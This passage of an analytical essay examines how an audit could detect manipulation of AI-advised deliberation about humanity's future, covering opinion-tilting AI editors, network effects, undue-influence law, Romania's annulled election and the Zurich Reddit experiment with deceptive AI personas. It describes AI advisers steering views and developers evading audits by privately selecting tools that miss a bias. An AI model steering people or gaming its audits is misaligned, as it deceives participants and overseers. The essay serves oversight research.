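Suppose that *k* is 0.1, *m* is 0.9, the average starting view of X is 0.5 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. The one-off tilt is then only 0.02. After one round the average has risen by 0.018, after five rounds by 0.062, and eventually by about 0.095. The tilt grows because people pass on views that the AI has already shifted, and the AI then shifts them again. The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are:

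| Stubbornness *k* | Amplification | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Gentler editing does less damage overall but is easier to underestimate. If the AI keeps 98 per cent of each opinion instead of 90, the one-off tilt falls to 0.004, which nobody would notice in a message. With *k* at 0.1, the average still rises by about 0.03, more than seven times the one-off tilt.

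The formula makes the strong assumptions that everyone is equally stubborn, that every message goes through the same AI, and that each person's total influence on others equals their total influence on her. It also assumes that the AI and people's starting views never change, and that people take the messages at face value. Real participants might discount the messages if they knew that an AI had edited them.

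Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real social networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They used the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits, let stubbornness vary between people, and had only some users edit their posts with AI. When 60 per cent did so, the long-run average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. The shift was largest when users began almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, so a close decision about X would be the most vulnerable to this distortion.

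The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings, and the researchers invented the users' opinions and stubbornness. They call for a large study on a real platform, because nobody has yet measured this kind of amplification among people.

An auditor could measure part of the problem directly if the organisers kept participants' unedited drafts. Plotting the edited scores against the originals gives a line with slope *m*, and the two scores are equal at ν. If individual edits vary by about 0.15 around the average, about 440 pairs of texts would usually be enough to detect a tilt of 0.02. Stubbornness is harder to measure, because the auditor would need to know how much each participant's view depends on what she hears. The auditor could therefore establish that an editor tilts messages long before it could estimate how much the tilt will shift participants' views.

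### The order of the votes

Some distortions need no AI. Suppose participants have three options: X, under which everyone becomes digital; *stay*, under which everyone keeps a biological body; and *split*, under which each person chooses. They rank the options as follows:

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | X | Stay | Split |
| 33,000 | Stay | Split | X |
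| 32,000 | Split | X | Stay |

In head-to-head votes, X beats stay by 67,000 to 33,000, stay beats split by 68,000 to 32,000, and split beats X by 65,000 to 35,000. These preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the organisers hold a vote between two of the options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. An official who lists the options alphabetically could therefore decide the outcome without knowing it.

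An auditor can check whether the order of votes affected the outcome by asking participants to rank all the options. If one option beats each of the others head to head, it will win in any voting order, provided that people vote as they rank. But the order of discussion may change the rankings. A panel that spends its first month on the suffering caused by ageing may weigh doubts about digital consciousness differently from a panel that starts with those doubts. Rankings collected at the end would not reveal this, so the auditor would have to compare panels that discussed the topics in different orders.

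### Who hears from whom

People often judge how common a view is by what they hear from the people around them. In a panel of 100, suppose five very active members support X and the other 95 oppose it. If each of the 95 hears regularly from those five and from two other members, 71 per cent of the people she hears from support X, although only 5 per cent of the panel does.

Lerman, Yan and Wu named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015) and studied when it occurs. Their simplest example is a network of 14 people, three of whom hold some view. If the three are well connected, each of the other 11 finds that at least half of their contacts hold the view. If three other people hold it instead, none of the remaining 11 does. The connections and the number of believers are the same in both cases. But if people adopt a view once most of their contacts hold it, the view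 eventually spreads to everyone in the first case but not in the second.

The illusion can be strong in larger networks too. In simulated networks of 10,000 people where a few had very many contacts, 60 to 80 per cent of people could find that most of their contacts held a view that only 5 per cent of the population shared. Lerman and colleagues found that the illusion is stronger when the people who hold the view have the most contacts, when the best-connected people are linked mainly to people with few contacts, and when the number of contacts varies widely from person to person. The effect was much weaker in networks where people had similar numbers of contacts.

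In a real network of political blogs, 60 to 70 per cent of the blogs could be linked mostly to blogs holding a view that only 20 per cent held. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a smaller example from a karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends. The researchers chose who held the view in both examples, so they show what is possible in these networks, but not how often people are misled in practice.

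In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues showed that a network can also favour one side when nobody has more connections than anyone else. Players in their voter game belonged to one of two parties and could see how some of the others intended to vote. They had an incentive to support their own party, but also to agree with the group. The arrangement of the network could swing the vote towards one party even when the parties were the same size and every player had equal influence.

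For example, twenty participants, ten for X and ten against, might meet in four groups of five. Three groups each contain three supporters and two opponents, and the fourth contains one supporter and four opponents. Each person hears only from the other four in her group and switches sides if at least three of them disagree with her. All six opponents in the first three groups switch, because each faces three supporters. In the fourth group, only the lone supporter switches. X now has 15 supporters out of 20, although the two sides began equal in size and everyone heard from the same number of people.

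The name comes from gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts so that the other side wastes its votes. Someone could arrange people this way on purpose, but the same pattern can arise because friends asked to sit together. MIT News reports that the researchers found similar patterns among politicians in the US federal government and eight European legislatures, and that these could have skewed more than 10 per cent of the vote in the game.

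Assigning people to groups by lottery removes any systematic advantage, although one side may still be lucky. Organisers could also correct the majority illusion by telling everyone the true average score. But people who might have held out for an unpopular argument may give up when they learn how few agree with them, so it would probably be better to publish the scores only after participants have had time to form their own views.

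An auditor who has a record of who heard from whom and everyone's scores can find out who was under the illusion by counting. Guaranteeing beforehand that a network could not mislead most of its members is much harder, because the auditor would have to consider every way that opinions might be distributed. Schierreich and Schlotter (2026) explain in *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* that this problem is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time. They found efficient methods for certain networks, including groups in which everyone hears from everyone else, with only a few links between the groups. Panels could have that structure if the organisers limited contact between them.

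### Models that learn from their users

The editing model above keeps the AI and people's starting views fixed, but neither would stay fixed for generations. Each new generation may take the prevailing opinion as its starting view. With the same numbers, the first generation moves from 0.5 to 0.595, the second moves from there to about 0.645, and the third reaches 0.671. Opinion approaches the AI's neutral point of 0.7, even though people in each generation partly hold to their starting views.

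Developers would probably also retrain the advisers on what participants write. If they did this after the first generation, the AI's neutral point might move to 0.595 as well. The new generation and the new AI would then agree on average, and an auditor who compared drafts with edited messages would find no tilt. But average support would still be 0.095 higher than it was before the AI began editing. This is a form of *lock-in*, in which a past influence becomes permanent because people and AIs keep learning it from each other.

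Real retraining might not follow this pattern, and could even undo the shift if people's starting views stayed at 0.5 and the AI learned from those. The auditor could distinguish these cases only if the organisers had kept the original model and a collection of texts from before anyone used it, because comparing the current AI with its current users would miss the change.

Feedback can also reduce the variety of views without moving the average. An AI that keeps 90 per cent of each opinion also shrinks the differences between opinions by a tenth. If ten successive models each learned from texts edited by the previous one, and nothing restored the lost variety, 35 per cent of the original spread would remain. Tsirtsis and colleagues review a model by Andrew Peterson in which an AI that leaves out unusual information gradually narrows what people know. They also review a finding by Anil Doshi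 and Oliver Hauser that AI help made writers' stories more creative individually but more similar to one another's.

Losing unusual views would be a serious problem for a long reflection, because the first people to recognise a moral mistake usually hold unusual views. An auditor should therefore track how varied the arguments are as well as the average score. The number of distinct arguments may fall because participants have refuted the bad ones, so the auditor would also need to check whether anyone had answered the arguments before they disappeared.

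### Arguments and situations that people are not ready for

Dai describes how advisers could corrupt people's values even while trying to help. Machine-learning systems often behave well on familiar inputs but badly on unfamiliar ones, or on inputs someone has found by looking for ways to make them fail. He sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI sincerely trying to find out what people want might come across arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or options that people find irresistible but would not choose on reflection.

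The danger grows as the adviser searches through more arguments. Suppose an argument's quality and its irrelevant features, such as its rhythm, vary independently and contribute equally to how convincing it seems. A participant asks her adviser for the most convincing argument it can find on either side. The argument it picks will probably be better than average, but half of its advantage will come from the irrelevant features. If the adviser chooses from 100 arguments instead of four, the average amount by which she overrates its pick more than doubles. A test for steering towards X would find nothing, because the adviser has no preferred conclusion.

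New situations can unsettle people's moral beliefs even when nobody argues against them. Most people believe that each person should have one vote, but they formed this belief in a world where nobody could make a million copies of themselves. If digital people can, the principle might give the copies a million votes or one between them, and people may have no stable intuition about which is right. Dai worries that AI could bring about many changes of this kind before people's moral thinking catches up. New technology has always done this to some extent, but AI could do it much faster.

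People have some protection because they can reason explicitly about intuitions that seem suspicious. This has served them well in circumstances very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that careful reasoning might reach the right answers, given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people, but he doubts that it would withstand a much more powerful search for weaknesses. Reasoning and intuition can go wrong together, as they seem to in cults.

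An auditor who doesn't know the right answer could still look for unstable values by describing the same situation in two ways. If participants support a vote for "every digital person" but oppose "a million votes for someone with a million copies", they have not yet worked out what they think, and an irreversible decision would be premature.

Persuasive errors might also make panels disagree with each other. Suppose panels' average scores have a standard deviation of 8 points without advisers and 12 points with them. With 50 panels in the first group and 950 in the second, chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. The difference would suggest that a panel's conclusion depended a good deal on which arguments its adviser happened to find. This test fails if the same bad argument appeals to everyone, because all the panels would then reach the same mistaken conclusion and their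 agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

### Changing the structure to see what happens

These distortions have different causes, but an auditor can test for most of them by changing the structure at random and checking whether the conclusions change. The organisers might choose two discussion orders, two patterns of contact within panels and two adviser models from different developers. This gives eight combinations, and a lottery could assign 125 panels to each.

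Every panel in this design contributes to all three comparisons, because for each feature 500 panels have one version and 500 the other. If panel averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, each comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 1.4 points, as good as an experiment that used all 1,000 panels to test only that feature. Detecting whether one feature changes the effect of another is harder. For example, the effect of the model would have to differ by about 2.8 points between the two discussion orders to have the same chance of being detected.

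Grisold and Schneider varied similar features in their simulated discussions, in which language models played the people. They tried three models, two kinds of social network and several instructions to the AI adviser, and compared the results with discussions that had no adviser. Averaged over 50 statements, the three models responded to the settings in broadly similar ways, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96, but on individual statements the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.38. Two advisers could therefore have similar effects in general but quite different effects on opinions about a particular question, which suggests that auditors should test advisers on the question that matters.

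Organisers can also vary an adviser's instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it supported conservative or liberal views, its edits shifted in the expected directions, and strongly conservative instructions could reverse its tilt on abortion. If a small change in the instructions changes a panel's conclusion, the auditor has found a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

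Effects that spread between panels are much harder to measure, because they also reach the panels used for comparison. The organisers could prevent this by dividing the 1,000 panels into 20 separate communities of 50 and giving each community a single version of the process. But they would have only 20 results to compare. If the communities' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of ten with ten would usually detect a shift only if it exceeded 2.5 points. The communities would also have to stay apart for as long as the feedback took to develop, perhaps for generations, and could not learn from each other.

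### No process without a structure

One objection is that every deliberation has some order, some pattern of contact and some way of passing on messages. Calling one version distorted seems to require an undistorted version for comparison, which may not exist. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) supports this objection for networks by proving that none is immune to a weak form of the illusion. Even when 101 people all hear from each other, if they split 51 to 50, each of the 51 has contacts who are divided 50 to 50, so most people cannot see which view is in the majority.

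A neutral adviser does not provide the missing baseline either. The neutral AI in Grisold and Schneider's simulation still moved average ratings, apparently by pulling groups back from extreme views towards the middle. That would be useful on many questions, but a view is not more likely to be right because it is in the middle. A neutral adviser in the eighteenth century might have pulled abolitionists towards a moderate position on slavery.

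The auditor can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting how much support for a conclusion varies across the orders, networks and models that participants consider acceptable. If support always falls between 58 and 61 per cent, nobody needs to decide which version was undistorted. If it ranges from 44 to 61 per cent, the choice of structure determines the result, and people have not yet reached a conclusion of their own.

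This test still requires a list of acceptable versions. Somebody who wanted X to pass could leave out every version in which it fails, and somebody who wanted to block X could add a strange version in which it fails. Participants would have to agree on the list in advance, as they would on a reference process. The test also cannot detect a distortion that all the versions share, such as a bias common to every available model.

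The auditor can also test for symmetry without a baseline, by asking whether a structure would treat supporters and opponents of X alike if they swapped seats. The four groups of five above fail this test, because an equally divided population produced 15 votes for X and would have produced 15 against if the two sides had swapped. Assigning seats by lottery passes, because each side has the same chance of getting the better seats.

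But a symmetrical process can still produce an arbitrary result. If people's collective preferences among X, stay and split form a cycle, drawing the order of the votes by lot gives each option a one in three chance of winning. That treats the options fairly, but humanity's future then depends on the draw.

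## Tracing the influence of interested parties

An official who wants X to win and knows how participants rank the options can choose an order of votes that favours X. The official can do this without saying anything false, and the conversation logs would look the same if the official had listed the options alphabetically. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to find out who made each decision about the process, what they stood to gain and who was paying them.

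### Decisions that can favour one side

An interested party could influence any of these six decisions without sending a single false message.

| Decision | How it could favour X | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Inviting more people from groups that already like X | The full list of people invited, how the organisers drew it up, and who declined or dropped out |
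| Framing the question | Asking whether to "end death" instead of whether to "give up the body" | Every draft of the question, with the name of whoever proposed each change |
| Selecting experts | Picking well-qualified people whose work the party has funded | The candidates considered, the reasons for rejecting some, and each expert's grants and income |
| Paying for advisers | Giving better advisers to the panels most likely to warm to X | Contracts, invoices, discounts and gifts of computing power |
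| Setting advisers' instructions | Asking for short answers, which leave out doubts about digital consciousness | Dated versions of each system prompt, with its author and any tests of alternatives |
| Ending the deliberation | Stopping when support for X is at a peak | A stopping rule published before the first panel meets, and a log of who saw the scores and when |

Small changes in recruitment can matter. Suppose participants under 40 give X an average score of 0.55 and older ones give it 0.45. If each group makes up half of the panels, the overall average is 0.50. If the organisers recruit 60 per cent from the younger group, the average rises to 0.51 before any discussion takes place.

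Choosing when to stop can be even more effective. Suppose average support for X is 0.49, but monthly polls vary independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.01. Any one poll has about a 16 per cent chance of showing support above 0.50. An official who can end the deliberation after any of twelve polls has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one result above 0.50. Every poll would be conducted honestly, so the auditor would need to know whether the organisers had fixed the end date before they saw the scores.

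These records usually show what someone decided but not why. They may show that the organisers recruited more young people, for example, but not whether they did so to sway the result or because too few took part in an earlier round. Rejected alternatives can help reveal the motive, as an adviser's unsent drafts do. If an official tried five wordings of the question on small groups and kept the one that produced most support for X, the auditor would learn more from the other four than from the one participants saw. A party may also act through others, for example by funding a foundation that funds the experts. The auditor could trace the money only if the rules required each organisation in the chain to open its accounts.

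### Undue influence in English law

Courts have long had to decide whether someone's consent was really her own. English law lets people undo a transaction they entered under undue influence. A leading modern case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), combined eight appeals. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence.

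Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, started by asking, as a judge had in 1807, "how the intention was produced". He thought it impossible to define unacceptable influence precisely, because relationships and ways of abusing them vary too much. The courts have therefore managed for two centuries without the kind of definition philosophers of manipulation are looking for. They also don't require the victim to show that the transaction was bad for her, so an auditor following their approach would not have to judge whether X is good.

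Instead of inspecting the victim's reasoning, a court looks at the relationship and the circumstances. Someone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But the other side has to produce evidence in reply if she establishes two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that person had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it.

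The more a transaction disadvantages someone, the more convincing the explanation for it has to be. Lord Nicholls gave the example of a poor father who persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future share of family property to pay his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, the law assumes that one person has influence over the other and lets nobody argue otherwise. It does not make this assumption about husband and wife. An AI adviser that a participant consults for years about her deepest values is more like a doctor than like a stranger who argues with her, so the organisers could reasonably make the same assumption about advisers.

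The second condition is harder to apply to a long reflection. Lord Nicholls defended it on the ground that courts would otherwise have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. But it depends on a shared sense of what people ordinarily do, and a long reflection may lead people to do new things. The condition comes from a case about a woman who gave almost all her property to the religious sisterhood she had joined, and it seems fair to ask for an explanation of such a gift. But a slave owner who freed all his slaves after long talks with a Quaker would also have acted against the ordinary motives of his class. An auditor who relied on this condition would therefore be most suspicious of the people whose values had changed most.

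### What independent advice establishes

Banks protect themselves in these cases by requiring the wife to see a solicitor. Under the Lords' rules, the solicitor meets her without her husband, explains the documents and the risk of losing her home, tells her the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to go ahead. If she does, the solicitor writes to the bank to confirm that he has explained the transaction.

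The confirmation is evidence that she knew what she was signing, but it doesn't establish that she was free of her husband's influence. The House of Lords recognised that a person can understand a transaction fully and still enter it under someone else's influence. The confirmation also doesn't mean that the solicitor approved, since she may sign against his advice for reasons of her own.

The Court of Appeal had gone further, holding that a solicitor had to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and stop acting for her if he could not. The Lords rejected this as a general rule. They also refused to make banks obtain a solicitor's confirmation that there had been no undue influence. Such a confirmation would be very close to the certificate that an auditor of the long reflection would issue. Lord Nicholls called the exercise "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive".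 Many wives would be outraged by the questions, solicitors usually lack the evidence to reach a conclusion, and in most cases the husband has probably done nothing wrong.

An auditor of the panels would have some advantages over a family solicitor. It might have years of conversation logs, and an irreversible decision about humanity's future justifies more expense than a second mortgage. But the objection that the result would be inconclusive would still apply. The Lords instead tried to make undue influence less likely, rather than discover whether it had happened. Lord Nicholls accepted that some wives would still be victims, and thought only a complete ban on such transactions could prevent this.

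The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) illustrates the simple rule for when a bank must take these precautions. A couple had remortgaged a house for £384,000, and the bank understood that £39,500 of this would pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts treated the loan as joint borrowing, which needs no special precautions, but the Supreme Court disagreed. If the bank can see that more than a trivial part of a loan will go towards one partner's debts, it must take the precautions, without estimating the risk in the particular couple's case. Organisers could adopt a similar rule for the panels. Participants would get independent advice whenever someone with a stake in X supplies, pays for or instructs an adviser, whether or not anyone suspected steering.

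That advice would help only if the second adviser was well informed and independent. Lawyers for the wives in Etridge argued that the existing system was a charade. The Lords responded by requiring banks to contact the wife directly, ask her to name a solicitor, and send that solicitor details of her husband's debts. In the panels, each participant could similarly choose a second adviser, which would receive the first adviser's instructions and the names of its funders.

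The Lords did allow the same solicitor to act for both husband and wife, partly to save money. They reasoned that a solicitor advising the wife owes his duties to her alone, and that she can claim damages if he is negligent. An AI adviser has no professional licence to lose and cannot pay damages, so this argument gives little reason to let one model advise both sides. A participant whose second adviser is a copy of the first has not received independent advice.

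### Romania's annulled election

Undue influence over an electorate is much harder to establish than undue influence over one person. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. He was little known and had averaged only about 5 per cent in the polls, according to *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities declassified notes from the country's intelligence services. On 6 December, after some people had already voted in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

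In the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the judges relied mainly on those notes. They made these findings about one candidate, whom they didn't name:

- He had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and exploited social media platforms' algorithms.
- His campaign material did not carry the labels that the law requires for electoral advertising.
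- He had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which contradicted the notes and was implausible for a campaign of that size.
- His extra exposure online had reduced the exposure of the other candidates.

The budget is probably the best evidence of the four, because it can show concealment without any theory of what persuades voters. But the court did not set out the payments or account records behind the intelligence services' conclusions.

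The judges also said the campaign had distorted the will of the voters, but they never estimated how many votes it had changed. Georgescu's rise from 5 per cent does not show this, because the polls may have missed his supporters, or he may have won people over late in the campaign with messages they would have accepted from anyone. The court had no comparable group of voters whom the campaign had not reached.

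Whether this gap matters depends on the standard for annulling an election. Ragone (2026), in *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round*, distinguishes three. Under the first, a court may annul an election because someone broke the rules, whatever the effect. Under the second, it requires proof that the breach changed the outcome. Under the third, an intermediate standard, it may annul over a severe breach whose effect remains uncertain.

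The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took something like the intermediate position in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It considered it too strict to require proof that the result had changed, but wanted irregularities serious enough to raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It listed Romania among the states that appear to go further and require that the irregularities more likely than not affected the result.

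The Commission did not judge the Romanian facts, but the court's ruling is hard to reconcile with several of its standards. A court that acts on its own initiative, as this one did, should explain why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the outcome. It should also hear the candidates concerned, and the Romanian ruling mentions no submissions from them. It should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because nobody else can verify it. Declassifying the notes let people read the intelligence services' conclusions, but not necessarily verify them.

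The Venice Commission also separated what a campaign says from who pays for it. It doubted that the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, since political statements are mostly protected opinion and success online breaks no rule. Undeclared funding, however, can be a violation. An auditor of the panels could likewise check payments and labels without deciding whether any message was manipulative, but a party that declared everything could still have an enormous influence.

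Most of the people who commented on the annulment had a stake in it. OSW reports that Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the run-off, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, who had finished third and missed the run-off, called annulment "the only correct solution", according to European Interest, a news site.

Outside commentators disagreed too. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, called the decision extreme and deeply concerning. *Venice Commission*, from the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argued that the annulment had violated the Commission's procedural standards. But *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from PISM, another Polish institute, treated the case as proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere in Western elections, although it described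 Russian support for Georgescu only as possible.

Critics had already questioned the court's impartiality after it barred another candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, in October 2024. Ragone describes suspicions that the ruling was meant to give Ciolacu an easier opponent in the run-off. Majorities controlled by his party had appointed five of the six judges behind it. This doesn't establish that the judges were biased, but an auditor who can refuse a certificate has power over the outcome, so participants should know who appointed the auditor.

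Payment records can also reveal an unexpected funder. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had found that National Liberal Party money paid for one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu, even though the party was backing a different candidate. The party denied that it had meant to promote him. If the report is right, inferring the funder from who benefited would have given the wrong answer.

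### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In the Romanian case, the court knew of a suspicious campaign but had no measure of its effect. By contrast, the people running an experiment on Reddit could count how many users' minds they seemed to have changed, but those users did not know about the experiment.

On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some accounts claimed relevant experience, such as being a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers also had a language model guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their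 earlier posts, so that it could tailor the argument to them.

According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish the study after the public reaction. The comparison is weak because they did not randomly assign posters to human or AI replies. The false identities also make the figure hard to interpret, because a sound argument about sexual violence may persuade people more when they believe it comes from a victim. Deltas don't show how much of the effect came from the argument itself.

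Reddit had removed some of the accounts on its own, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when the researchers told them. The moderators told users the following month. Every comment had been public, so a complete log of the conversations already existed, but it did not show that one team controlled the accounts or that a model had written the comments.

The records that did show this were held by the university's ethics commission, which had reviewed the project, and by the researchers, who had the prompts and a list of the accounts. An interested party that wanted X to win would have similar records but no plan to reveal them. Panel organisers could prevent the simplest version of this by verifying that each participant is a real person. They could also require anyone who experiments on participants to register the study with the auditor beforehand, and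 protect employees who report an unregistered one, since insiders may be the only people who can trace seemingly independent influence to a single source.

### Developers who supply the advisers and the audit

The company that makes the AI advisers may be able to influence more of the process than anyone else. It trains the model, sets its default behaviour and can offer it to the organisers at a discount. It may also have a large stake in the outcome. If humanity became digital, every person would need computing power for as long as they lived, and a company that sold it would profit greatly.

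Both conditions in Etridge would then arguably hold, since participants trust the adviser and a conclusion that makes its owner rich calls for an explanation. By analogy, the developer would have to produce evidence that its adviser had behaved properly, and participants would not have to prove that it hadn't. This seems fair, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But it gives the developer a reason to select evidence that helps its case, which is easier if it also supplies the auditing tools.

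Suppose five tools each have a 60 per cent chance of exposing a bias towards X, and their errors are independent. An auditor who picked one at random would miss the bias 40 per cent of the time. If the developer first ran all five in private, there would be about a 92 per cent chance that at least one found nothing, and the developer could recommend that one to the auditor. The developer could still truthfully say that the tool catches 60 per cent of biased advisers in general.

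The auditor should choose its tools before the developer has tried them on the adviser, and the developer should disclose every test it has run, including those it abandoned. Organisers can also check whether a tool is biased towards the developer that made it by planting 100 cases of steering that would benefit the developer and 100 that would harm it, matched for difficulty. If the tool caught 80 of the harmful cases but only 60 of the beneficial ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error, and the auditor should stop relying on the tool.

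Using a rival company's tools would help with some biases, because a rival has a reason to look hard for faults. The rival also has a reason to exaggerate them, so the auditor would need to check its findings. A larger problem is that rivals can have the same interests. If every developer sells computing power, they all have a financial stake in whether people become digital.

A university or public body might have no stake in X itself but still depend on developers for money, computing power and access to models. The organisers could reduce this dependence by charging every developer a fee and paying auditors from the pooled money, regardless of what they find. They could also bar auditors from taking jobs with a developer for some years after an audit. That would make auditors harder to recruit, because many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that make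 them.

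## Issuing or refusing the certificate

Even an auditor who has the records and depends on nobody with a stake in X cannot defend a bare statement that the deliberation was free of manipulation, because people disagree about what manipulation is and every available test misses some of it. A defensible certificate makes a narrower claim and gives readers the figures they need to decide how far to rely on it.

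### What the certificate would contain

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a standard structure for reports on AI companies, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the panels, an auditor might fill in a certificate like this:

| Entry | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Standard | Advisers avoided the tactics that participants had banned before anyone proposed X, and organisers declared all instructions and funders |
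| Records seen | Every system prompt and model version; full logs of 50 panels drawn by lottery; declared meetings with interested parties |
| Threats tested | Hidden instructions, selected arguments, a trained-in preference for X, tilted editing, the order of votes, undeclared payments |
| Chance of a false pass | For each threat, the share of planted cases that the audit missed |
| Chance of a false alarm | The share of clean trial deliberations that the audit refused |
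| Not examined | Conversations outside the panels; most of the training data; whatever shaped participants' views before the first meeting |
| Expiry | Void if anyone changes an adviser or its instructions before the vote |

Auditors can certify that the process met this standard, but not that people reflected in the right way. In a comment on viatopia, Wei Dai argues that building a viatopia seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, an account of how to deliberate about values so convincing that everyone accepts it. Until somebody produces such an account, people who reject the standard can reasonably ignore the certificate.

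The list of what the auditor did not examine guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*, drawing a conclusion about the whole from an accurate finding about a part. A company's main product may behave well while other versions are riskier. Similarly, the auditor might correctly find the panels' standard adviser fair without learning that 50 panels used a customised one.

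Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding, which could happen within days. But withdrawing a certificate after an irreversible decision can't undo the decision. The organisers should therefore leave the advisers unchanged from the start of the audit until the vote. They should also publish the certificate early enough for other people to challenge it before anyone acts on X.

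The level of assurance matters most when the developer is an interested party. Brundage and colleagues define four levels. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company provides. Audits at the two lowest levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Only the highest level is meant to rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two was feasible yet.

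### What a pass is worth

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody or something steered the deliberation, and that the audit passes 90 per cent of clean processes. If it also passes 40 per cent of steered ones, the chance of steering after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10 per cent

So the audit has only halved the original suspicion. If it passes just 5 per cent of steered processes, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.4 per cent. The result also depends on how suspicious people were to begin with:

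| Chance of steering before the audit | After a pass, if the audit misses 40% | After a pass, if it misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 31% | 5.3% |

People will disagree about the first column, so the auditor should publish the error rates and let readers supply their own starting point.

A single miss rate can hide a weakness. Suppose half of all steering is crude and the audit misses 5 per cent of it, while the other half is subtle and the audit misses 75 per cent. The average miss rate is 40 per cent. But an interested party that reads the certificate will choose subtle steering, and if all interested parties do so, a pass lowers the chance of steering only from 20 to 17 per cent. The specimen certificate therefore gives a separate miss rate for each threat.

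Organisers can estimate these rates by planting steering in trial deliberations, but they need many trials. An audit that catches all 20 planted cases could still have a true miss rate of 14 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor would have to catch 59 planted cases without missing any. The estimate would still cover only the kinds of steering that the organisers planted.

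Several weak audits can add up to a strong one if they fail in different cases. Three audits that each miss 40 per cent of steered processes will together miss 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, if their errors are independent. If they all fail in the same cases, they will still miss 40 per cent, because the second and third audits will detect nothing that the first missed.

The three audits' errors will probably be partly correlated. Suppose a quarter of steered processes involve a method that none of the audits can detect, and the audits make independent errors on the rest. If each audit misses 40 per cent of steered processes overall, all three together miss about 26 per cent, and adding a hundred more audits of the same sort would never bring this below 25 per cent. A fourth audit that uses different evidence, such as payment records instead of conversation logs, would help far more.

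Requiring a pass from every audit also causes more false alarms. If three independent audits each fail 10 per cent of clean processes, 27 per cent of clean processes will fail at least one. Requiring only two passes out of three cuts this to 3 per cent, but the audits then miss 35 per cent of steered processes, only slightly fewer than one audit alone would miss.

### How election auditors limit the risk

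Some election officials already run audits with a stated maximum chance of error. A *risk-limiting audit* checks a machine count by having people read a random sample of paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 10 per cent, the audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

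Suppose the machines report that the winner received 60 per cent of the vote. Lindeman and Stark's simplest method works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1, and draw a ballot at random.
2. If it is a vote for the winner, multiply the score by 1.18. If it is a vote for anyone else, multiply by 0.82.
3. If the score rises above 9.9, stop and confirm the result.
4. If it falls below 0.011, count every ballot by hand.
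5. Otherwise, draw another ballot.

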